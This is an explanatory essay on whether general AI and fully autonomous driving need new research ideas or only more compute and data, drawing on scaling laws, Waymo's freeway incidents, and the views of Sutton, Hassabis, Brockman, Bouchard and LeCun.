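# Do general AI and self-driving need new ideas or only more scale?

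## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Full autonomous driving means a machine drives and no human has to be ready to take over. Forecasters disagree, sometimes by decades, about when either will arrive, and much of the disagreement is about what is holding the technology back. Some believe that more computing power, data, testing and engineering will overcome the remaining obstacles. Others believe that at least some of the obstacles are problems nobody yet knows how to solve, so larger versions of present systems will not be enough.

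### Two kinds of obstacle

Roadworks illustrate the difference. A driving system that has seen very few of them might cope with the usual row of cones but fail when a crew closes a lane with barrels and a parked truck. Each new layout engineers add to its training data removes some failures, and after enough layouts the failures become very rare. Another system could see any number of roadworks and still not learn what a closed road means: that people may be standing on it, that the surface may be missing, and that a cone lying on its side does not reopen the lane. This system learns more about how closures look from more examples, but it still fails whenever a closure looks different from those it has seen.

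The system that has seen too little faces a *quantitative bottleneck*, an obstacle that more of what developers already use (compute, data, test miles, engineering) would remove. The system that lacks the idea of a closed road faces a *qualitative bottleneck*, an obstacle that only a new method or concept would remove. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued for a qualitative bottleneck in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, saying he had seen nothing to suggest that more compute would make AI reliable without innovation.

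A lack of scale and a missing idea can look the same from the outside. In April and May 2026, driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove into closed stretches of freeway in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, attributes this to the cars "failing to recognize the construction zone", giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo had updated the software on its driverless fleet by the end of June. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of its cars entered another closure on November 5, and that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. These incidents fit two explanations.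 The cars may still need more examples of roadworks, or the update may have dealt with particular patterns and left a deeper gap.

Better evidence comes from holding the method fixed, increasing the data or compute, and counting failures on the task in question. The bottleneck is probably quantitative if failures keep falling at a steady rate, and probably qualitative if they stay level while other things improve. The count has to cover only that task, because average performance across all driving can improve for years while roadworks stay just as hard.

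The remaining failures also help show whether a system lacks examples or a concept. A system that lacks examples fails mostly in situations it has rarely encountered, while one that lacks a concept also fails in familiar situations when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the color of traffic cones. Once someone has solved a problem, researchers can check whether the old method would have solved it with the same extra resources. This is the cleanest comparison, but it comes too late to help with forecasting.

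### What a scaling law is

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

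Three amounts describe a training run: the model size N, which is the number of parameters; the data D, counted in tokens; and the training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) uses the approximation that C is 6 × N × D. Hoffmann and colleagues tested that paper's conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by this approximation took about 6 × 10^23 operations.

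A *scaling law* is a measured regularity by which a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), examined such trends across more than seven orders of magnitude, a range of over ten million to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form, which in plain notation is:

L = E + A × C^(−a)

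L is the model's error on examples outside its training data. C is compute, although model size or data can take its place. A sets the initial amount of removable error, and the exponent a sets how fast that error shrinks as C grows. E is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited compute. In language, Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text, meaning its built-in unpredictability. For example, nobody can be sure whether a sentence that begins "She moved to" will continue with Paris or Lima.

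Researchers find these numbers by training many models and fitting a curve. As *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) recounts, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their formula gives model size and data a term each:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In this version, if a developer keeps enlarging the model without adding data, the error levels off at E plus the data term. More data would lower it further, but this plateau is often mistaken for the lowest error possible.

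The removable part of the error is A × C^(−a), where C is compute. Halving it means multiplying compute by 2^(1/a), so progress takes more compute when the exponent a is smaller.

| Exponent a | Compute needed to halve the error above E | To halve it twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | about 1 million times |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | about 1 trillion times |

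With an exponent of 0.5, the limit is quantitative, and a developer can afford to remove it with the next budget. With an exponent of 0.05, the limit is still quantitative because more compute would remove it, but in practice no developer can afford that much compute. If a training run costs $100 million, a run a million times larger costs $100 trillion at the same prices, which is close to the yearly output of the world economy. If the error has a floor E, no amount of compute is enough for a task that requires an error below E, whatever the exponent.

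Language models fall between the extremes in the table. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the exponent on model size is about 0.34, and the best model size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.45. Multiplying these gives an exponent on compute of about 0.15, so halving the removable error takes roughly 90 times the compute.

Such small exponents may result from a *long tail* of rare patterns. In driving, the long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to determine how safe a car is. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) models training as learning progressively rarer patterns, where the k-th most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to k^(−α). If α is 1.1, the share of cases not covered by the n most common patterns is roughly proportional to n^(−0.1), so halving that share requires learning about a thousand times as many patterns. Developers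 have begun to measure whether driving software follows this kind of curve.

### Why the line between them blurs

Researchers cannot tell where the qualitative bottleneck begins by fitting the formula and reading off E. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) applies the standard formula to curves whose true floor is exactly zero. The fit still gives a floor, whose share ranges from 0.01 to 0.98 depending on the curve's shape. A curve that seems to flatten is therefore weak evidence of a real limit.

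Even a real floor on error applies only to a particular setup, so a better method or a different kind of input can lower it when more parameters and more of the same data would not. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the floor into a part that extra context can resolve and a part that it cannot, and more parameters and data change neither. The first part includes the error of a car whose cameras cannot see past a truck. More training on the same camera images will not reveal a road closure ahead, but a radio message from the road crew would. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) also ties the floor to the training data, defining it as the lowest error a model can reach on a test given the data it trained on.

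A new method that shifts the whole curve by a constant factor has the same effect as more compute. Researchers usually report this as a gain in *algorithmic efficiency* (how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of ability). According to *Fast and Simplex* (2025), most proposed techniques shift the error without changing the exponent. Some do change it. Epoch AI, a research group, describes an experiment comparing the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was equal to 6.3 times the compute in small runs and 26 times in runs thirty times larger. In such cases, the old method needs an ever larger multiple of the compute to match the new one, and at some point scaling it up is no longer a practical substitute.

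Hindsight also makes obstacles harder to classify. In December 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented the dispute as a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic (Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*). His Skeptic objected that nobody had shown a way to increase a language model's underlying abilities with *reinforcement learning*, training by trial and error with rewards for good outcomes. It was reasonable then to call this a missing method. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a standard stage of training and spend heavily on it, so the same obstacle now looks like a matter of budget. The fair way to classify an obstacle is by what people knew how to do at the time of the forecast.

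### What would count as success

The answer also depends on what counts as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it more loosely as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, and rejects any definition based on a stock of skills. Under this definition, a system that acquired a large set of skills inefficiently does not qualify.

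The answer depends partly on which definition is used. A system that had learned every office job from enormous numbers of examples could meet the charter's test but fail Bouchard's. Under Bouchard's definition, scale is enough only if it makes learning more efficient. Unless otherwise noted, AGI below means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

Driving has firmer definitions. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of automation in its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) restates Levels 1 to 5 in plain words.

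| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Stays fully engaged |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together, in some circumstances | Stays fully engaged |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits of place and conditions | Rides as a passenger within those limits |
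| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Rides as a passenger |

A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels at different times. It describes the role the designers intended for the system, not how well the system performs that role.

The limits in the Level 4 row make up the *operational design domain*, which is the set of places, speeds and conditions in which a driving system is approved to work. In an earlier permit, for example, the California DMV approved Waymo for parts of two counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, including in rain and light fog. Domains can shrink as well as grow. After Waymo's cars entered flooded streets in 2026, the company tightened the weather limits on their operation as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo's freeway rides for the public began in November 2025 and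 stopped a year later in all five regions that had them. By comparison, Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counted 15 metropolitan areas with driverless service on ordinary streets.

Level 4 and Level 5 differ only in their domain. For driving, then, the dispute is largely about whether a company can use its existing methods to keep enlarging the domain until no important limits remain.

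### Limits of law, cost and consent

Some limits are neither quantitative nor qualitative in the sense used here, because they would remain even if the technology worked. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW and Mercedes-Benz began selling Level 3 systems and then pulled back. The equipment cost €6,000 to €7,000, few customers wanted it, and the manufacturer is liable whenever the system is driving. BMW is dropping its version from this year's updated 7 Series for lack of profitable demand. Law alone can also hold back a vehicle. A company whose design does not meet existing US vehicle standards must seek an exemption, and NHTSA must publish a notice and invite public comment on each application.

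Public consent is harder to measure. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes a California state senator who objected to Waymo's growth with so little local control. It also reports that the company's co-chief executive believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety. In practice these limits mix with technical ones. California's freeway ban is a legal limit, but it will lift only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults that led to it. When a forecast fails because of a regulator or a weak market, the failure is little evidence about whether the engineering needed a new idea, so a scorecard of predictions has to count such cases separately.

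### Why the answer matters for dates

We can estimate when a given amount of compute will be available by extrapolating its growth. If the compute available for a training run grows fourfold each year, it increases a thousandfold in five years and a millionfold in ten, so we can estimate a date for even the wall-like case in the table above. Such dates are less reliable than they look. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann and colleagues' formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula also predicts only average error, which doesn't directly measure the ability to do a job.

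Discoveries do not follow such a curve. Patel's Skeptic compares scaling to adding jet fuel to an airplane in the hope of reaching the moon. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* argues that the time to AGI depends on how long it takes to solve several basic research problems, and that progress in basic science is hard to predict. It adds that trends are ambiguous evidence, because AGI looks near if we extrapolate the general progress of AI but centuries away if we extrapolate the slow progress the essay sees on those problems.

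In 2023, Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. To be that confident, Bouchard has to assume that AGI needs several discoveries that have not yet been made. The unpredictability of science alone is not enough, because an unpredictable discovery could also come next year.

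## The view that scale is enough, or needs one or two more ideas

Patel's 70% estimate covered scaling together with better algorithms and hardware. People who accept that wording still disagree about how much the algorithms have to change. The strong view is that developers can reach general AI by scaling up and refining the methods they already know. The moderate view is that large models will be the base of a general AI but lack something that may take one or two big ideas to supply.

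In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, published in April 2026, Brockman said the company had settled the debate about how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI". OpenAI had by then abandoned video generation to concentrate on them. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, gave Sequoia Capital an interview titled *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. But he also expected diminishing returns from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and thought reasoning would define 2025 instead. The view that scale is enough therefore doesn't require every kind of scaling to keep producing large gains, because developers can move to another way of using compute when one yields less.

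### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument behind this confidence comes from Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, and his short essay draws on 70 years of AI research. Its argument has four premises:

1. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so within a little more than the length of a typical research project, far more of it becomes available.
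2. Building human knowledge of a problem into a program helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added complexity makes the program harder to scale.
3. Search (trying out many possibilities) and learning keep improving as compute grows.
4. Time that researchers spend on one approach is time they don't spend on the other.

Sutton concludes that general methods that exploit computation work best in the long run, by a large margin. He therefore argues that researchers should build systems that can discover knowledge, rather than build the knowledge in.

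He supports the second and third premises with historical examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn what to look for replaced programs that searched for edges.

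Sutton chose these cases because compute won in each of them, so they don't show how often it fails. They also involved new ideas. Learning by self-play mattered in Go, as did search at scale, but it had little part in the 1997 chess program. In speech recognition, Sutton writes, massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". His argument is a good reason to bet on a class of methods. The strong view also assumes that today's language models belong to that class and will not level off before they reach general AI.

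### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

The scaling laws seemed to support that assumption. Sutton had argued that compute would win, but he had not estimated how much improvement a given amount would bring. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues measured this for language models. Their results favored using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. Developers were already building much larger models. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer.

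Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues measured the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and data. They found instead that the two should grow at about the same rate, so developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Their test model, Chinchilla, outperformed much larger models trained on less text. The 2020 paper had reported a real trend, but people had taken the wrong advice from it about how to divide compute.

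The new advice made data more valuable, and people began to worry that developers would run out of it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that there was some truth in this worry, but that developers could still get more out of existing architectures and data. Developers also found another use for compute, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts coding or mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and training rewards the correct ones. Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. Part of the progress since 2022 has therefore come from a use of compute that neither scaling-law paper measured.

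### Brockman's "AGI era"

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the product of its largest training run so far. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that it was the company's first model pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training). Astra scored 66% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, and 99.9% with a richer set of tools. OpenAI's previous best model had scored 7.8%. Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

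Brockman hedged his claim that AGI had arrived. He said it had come in bits and pieces, not in the single moment he once expected. He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, though he added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Before the announcement, he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

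Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an irrelevant marketing term, according to Information Age. He also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the magazine he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He expected it to fail at some trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, saw meaningful progress toward generalization but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

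If AGI means matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks, Brockman's evidence is too narrow, because it covers only a high score on one test and great skill with a computer. Even if he were right, his claim would not settle whether scale was enough. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's architecture, as Brockman confirmed to Stratechery, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the jump from 7.8% to 66% came from the larger training run and how much from new methods.

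### One or two missing ideas

Hassabis is the clearest representative of the moderate view. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs. His candidates were:

- continual learning, meaning that a model learns lastingly from experience after its release
- better memory, including a way to keep only the important parts of what a model has read
- better long-term reasoning and planning.

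He was not sure that scaling existing ideas would fail to provide these, but if pushed he leaned toward needing something new.

In February Hassabis added consistency to his list of what AI systems lack. Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* reports his point that systems able to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still get elementary problems wrong when the problems are worded in a certain way. By April he thought existing techniques might reach AGI with some incremental innovation, as he said in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*. Transformer reports that he puts the odds that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. In October he moved his date for AGI forward to 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026).

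Hassabis and Brockman disagree about how much is missing partly because Hassabis has a more demanding definition of general AI. He requires a system to have every cognitive ability that humans have, including the ability to come up with a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. A model that did most office work better than people but never produced an original scientific idea could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but not his.

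In remarks that Transformer quotes, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he says, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He still plans on using large computers, but he expects the next large gain to come from research, and he doesn't estimate the odds of finding it.

Altman's position is less clear. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, quotes him as betting that there is another architecture to find that would be as big a gain over the Transformer as the Transformer was over the LSTM. Marcus's title goes further than the quotation, in which Altman does not say that AGI depends on such an architecture. Marcus also recalls that Altman had claimed fourteen months earlier to know how to build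 AGI. The two statements conflict if AGI requires the new architecture, but not if the architecture would only make AGI faster to reach.

Even a shortcut of that size would matter a great deal, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale in the Epoch AI experiment described above. A second gain like that would bring forward any forecast date based on compute growth. OpenAI seems to take the possibility seriously, as it has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, to study new architectures, according to the publication Transformer.

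### Where the two views part

People who think scale is enough and people who think one or two more ideas are needed both expect large models to be part of the first general AI. Hassabis thinks the only debate is whether these models are a key component or the only one. Both camps also expect more compute to keep improving the models, so another record on a general benchmark is weak evidence for either side.

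Brockman and Hassabis differ on whether the gaps on Hassabis's list will close as developers enlarge and refine what they have. Memory is one example. Many AI agents now write notes to themselves in a scratchpad and read them later. Brockman told Stratechery that this had worked far better than expected. Two years earlier, he said, people thought models would need to take in very long texts at once. He considers it a detail whether a model stores its memories in notes or in its weights (its parameters). Hassabis wants something deeper than putting a user's data in front of the model. Ideally, he says, the model itself would change over time.

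The two views lead to different expectations:

| What to watch | If known methods are enough | If an idea is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of memory, planning and consistency as models grow | Keep falling | At least one kind stays level while other scores improve |
| Agents that keep notes | Get better at a job the longer they do it | Remember facts about the job but stop getting better at it |
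| A new architecture | Makes general AI cheaper or earlier | Does something that larger versions of the old one could not |
| A developer with less compute | Stays behind | Can overtake on one of the gaps by finding the idea first |

It may be hard to say which side was right, because both allow for innovation. Brockman describes progress as a smooth exponential that, viewed closely, consists of paradigm shifts. Hassabis says that scaling itself involves innovation. If someone achieved continual learning by modifying a familiar training algorithm, Brockman could call it a refinement, and Hassabis could call it one of his two missing ideas.

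Whether an idea counts as new depends on what people knew how to do at the time of the forecast. In January 2026 Hassabis said that nobody had yet found a technique that lets a large model keep changing as it is used. A new algorithm that does this would support the moderate view that scale needs one or two more ideas, while getting the same result from larger models with better notes would support the strong view that scale is enough. Hassabis's even odds are hard to prove wrong because they allow for either outcome. His list is more useful because in it he said in advance what scale might not fix.

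### A trend does not explain itself

The main objection to both views, and especially to the strong one, is that a scaling curve shows that error has fallen as compute has grown, but not why, so we can't use it to determine what would make the improvement stop. Sutton's essay describes how programs built on human knowledge also improved before they leveled off. A researcher in the middle of that period could have extended the trend and wrongly predicted that the improvement would continue.

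Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that a language model is like a net: adding data and parameters makes the mesh finer, but some small holes always remain. He doubts that such a model can invent anything truly new on its own, and his company combines language models with symbolic reasoning. The company's showcase results include a strong, light and flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. When the article's writer and her editor gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, it produced something similar. This shows how hard it is to find a clear example of such a hole, though it doesn't refute Cao's general point.

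Defenders of scaling reply that the trend has continued past many predicted limits. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Brockman recalled people who accepted that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) worked for computer vision but said it would never work for machine translation. It worked in 2014, and he says the same happened in one subfield after another. Hassabis says DeepMind never shared the recent worry that progress was tailing off, because it kept seeing large improvements.

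This record is a good reason to doubt the next announced limit. It is weaker support for the claim that present methods are enough, because the trend continued while new methods from the same family kept appearing. The translation systems of 2014 used LSTMs and similar networks, and Google researchers introduced the Transformer only in 2017. A forecaster who said in 2014 that larger versions of those systems would be enough might have been right in principle, but would have missed the Transformer's growing advantage.

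The strong view is easier to defend with an explanation of why the curve falls. One explanation, mentioned earlier, is that a network learns rarer and rarer patterns as training grows. If that is right, we should expect continued gains on anything that appears in the training data, though each gain will take more training than the last. But we would have no reason to expect gains on things that are not in the data, such as what a new employer will want from a model after its release.

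### What Sutton thinks now

People often cite the bitter lesson in support of language models, but its author, Sutton, has become one of their best-known critics. He has called large-scale pretraining a dead end for superintelligence, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). But in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he also calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, which he puts at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

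Sutton sees large language models as both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, as the lesson recommends, but their knowledge comes from a finite supply of text written by people. He suspects that this reliance on human knowledge will eventually hold them back, as it held back the chess programs that relied on it. At MIT in May, he left the question open, saying we would have to see whether another approach supersedes them.

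Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model's weights stop changing once training ends. He argues that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains other minds. Any system's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and the system has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. He rejects synthetic data (training examples that a program generates) for the same reason, since a small program can't generate a world as complex as the real one.

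The interviewers replied that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, apparently successfully. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, answered that engineers had to build those simulators and correct them when they were wrong. He would rather have the system learn its own model of the world and correct it from experience. The engineers' approach does require this work, but that does not show it will fail. Their share of the work may also shrink. Siegler quotes a report that earlier OpenAI models helped to supervise Astra's training.

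Sutton and Javed want systems that never stop learning. But when a neural network learns from a single new example, it tends to overwrite what it had learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says this is "totally curable". Each weight would have its own learning speed, so most would barely change when the network learns something new, and the network would regularly receive new random units to learn with. Javed thinks developers could also use these algorithms in language models, but only by training a new model with them from the start.

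Sutton still expects computation to win, but he thinks the field is held back by the lack of the right algorithm to use it. Hassabis also thinks continual learning may need a new idea, but he hopes to combine continual learning with today's large models. If that works, Sutton's main argument against language models will be much weaker. The field will look more likely to have chosen the wrong base if repeated attempts fail. Sutton has no large system of his own yet. He told the audience at MIT that he cannot demonstrate his design at scale mainly because reliable continual learning does not exist yet.

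## The view that basic research problems remain unsolved

Sutton's main objection to language models is that they lack continual learning. In the November 2025 essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Yarrow Bouchard argues that larger versions of current models will not solve six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability.

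### Six unsolved problems

*Hierarchical planning* means carrying out a task that contains smaller tasks, which contain smaller ones still. Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which includes stepping over the cat. If the cat gets up, a planner has to change that step without losing track of the larger task. Office work also requires this kind of planning, as when a manager breaks a goal like entering a new market into months of smaller jobs. According to Transformer, language models are getting better at such work but are often unreliable on long tasks. Some researchers suspect that they lack a good *world model*, an internal model that predicts how the world will change, including in response to one's own actions. If so, more text may not help much, because it mostly records what people did and seldom what would have happened if they had acted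 differently.

Hassabis's list also includes *continual learning*. A new employee told once that a client pays only in euros remembers it, but a language model has to find the fact in its notes each time. A larger model would have to do the same, because it too stops learning when its training ends.

*Learning from video* is hard, according to Bouchard, because video has no equivalent of words. A language model chooses the next token from a fixed list, often of around 100,000 entries, and can give each entry a probability. Pixels mean nothing on their own and combine in far too many ways to list. A picture of just 1,000 black or white dots has about 10^301 possible versions. To predict what a car will do as it nears a red light, a model probably needs to know that cars keep to roads and that red means stop. But the number of possibilities can't be the whole difficulty, because a passage of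 1,000 tokens has even more possible versions than the picture, and language models cope by predicting one token at a time.

*Data efficiency* is how few examples a learner needs to master something. Bouchard's example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It could not learn the game from scratch by trial and error, so it first imitated 971,000 human games. At ten minutes a game, that is 18.5 years of continuous play. Bouchard estimates that this is a thousand to ten thousand times what a person needs to reach a similar level. AlphaStar then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach Grandmaster level, at least a thousand times what a professional could play in a lifetime.

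More data compensates for poor data efficiency without improving it. This is enough where experience is easy to generate, as in a game that thousands of computers can play at once, and the limit there is scale. More data is not a solution where experience is scarce, because no system can get thousands of years of practice at treating a disease that only 200 people have had.

Bouchard uses *generalization* to mean coping with things that the training data barely covers. *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, gives an example from earlier language models. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. Models had seen this puzzle so often that they gave the usual answer to altered versions in which it made no sense. Developers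 corrected the answers to those prompts, but small changes to the prompts brought the failure back. According to the chapter, over 25,000 people work full time reviewing such failures and writing better answers. Critics see this as the roadworks problem again, because each new example fixes one case without teaching the model the concept.

*Reliability* is a different kind of problem, because Bouchard accepts that more data improves it. A company that uses AI to summarize financial documents saves little if someone still has to check every summary. In 2023 Sutskever told Patel that if language models disappointed economically, reliability would be the most likely reason, though he did not expect them to disappoint. Bouchard argues that each step from 90% to 99% to 99.9% reliability takes exponentially more data. If mistakes fell at the same rate as the removable error in Hoffmann and colleagues'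 fit, cutting them tenfold would take roughly three million times the compute, which no developer could afford.

Bouchard's pessimism about dates depends on how separate the six problems are. Suppose researchers have an even chance of solving each one within ten years. The chance of solving all six is then 1 in 64 if the problems are unrelated, but 1 in 2 if a single discovery would solve them all. Some overlap seems likely, since a system that could learn a lasting lesson from one example would be better at both data efficiency and continual learning. Bouchard also says that language models have made no progress on any of the six, which is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that the models are getting better at planning.

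### Why LeCun thinks predicting words is not enough

Yann LeCun has made the most developed argument that language models are the wrong base for human-level AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025.

LeCun says we should judge intelligence by how fast a system learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn quickly, not by how many skills it has already been trained in. He made this argument in a September 2026 keynote to computer-vision researchers, which 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* gives in Chinese. A ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher the first time someone asks, and LeCun says nobody can yet build an AI that does the same.

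He says language models do so well at other things because text consists of discrete symbols, whose order is fairly predictable in code and mathematics. Most information about the real world is much less predictable, he said in Seoul in October, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026). Cameras and other sensors produce many continuous, noisy values, and much of what they will record next does not depend on anything they have recorded so far. When a camera films the corner of a room, for example, the next frame depends on whether someone outside the shot walks in. In the scaling formula, this uncertainty is part of the floor, E.

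A model that predicts pixels must produce a value for every leaf on a windblown tree. If a leaf could move left or right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a blur between the two. LeCun concludes that predicting pixels is the wrong task, because so much of the effort goes into unpredictable details that don't matter.

LeCun also thinks that text carries too little information. A typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 10^14 bytes, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. He compares this with what a four-year-old has seen, assuming two million optic-nerve fibers each carry about one byte per second. 雷峰网's transcript gives the child 60,000 waking hours, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours. At 11 waking hours a day, the child would still have taken in about 10^14 bytes.

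This comparison is weaker evidence against scaling than it seems. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a learner may gain much less from a byte of visual data than from a byte of text. If models lack only visual data, developers can train them on video, which would still be scaling. LeCun's case for a new idea therefore depends on his claim that predicting pixels is a poor way to learn from video.

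### What JEPA predicts instead

LeCun's alternative is the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which he introduced in 2022. An encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, makes a compact representation of what the model has seen. An encoder also makes one of what comes next. A third part, the predictor, tries to get from the first representation to the second. If x is what the model has seen and y is what follows, the two methods reduce different errors:

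- Pixel prediction reduces the distance between the predicted y and the real y.
- JEPA reduces the distance between Predictor(Encoder(x)) and Encoder(y).

JEPA's encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as how leaves move, and keep predictable ones, such as where a car is heading. But if the encoder turned every input into the same numbers, prediction would be perfect and useless, so researchers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

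Meta tested the idea with V-JEPA 2, a video model from June 2025. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reprints the results. The researchers first trained the model on over a million hours of internet video, then trained a version of it on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how a given movement would change the scene. To plan, the system compares the predicted results of possible movements with a picture of the goal. It controlled robot arms in two labs to pick up and place objects, although the researchers had collected no data from the robots there.

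Learning to control a robot from 62 hours of robot video is a good result for data efficiency, but the model had already trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The robot's task, moving an object across a table, is also much easier than loading a dishwasher.

LeCun founded AMI Labs to take this work further. "World model" has become a loose term, and some companies use it for systems that generate video. LeCun uses it for something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026). AMI Labs is building models of this kind that learn abstract representations from sensor data and use them to plan. It hopes to apply them in industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare.

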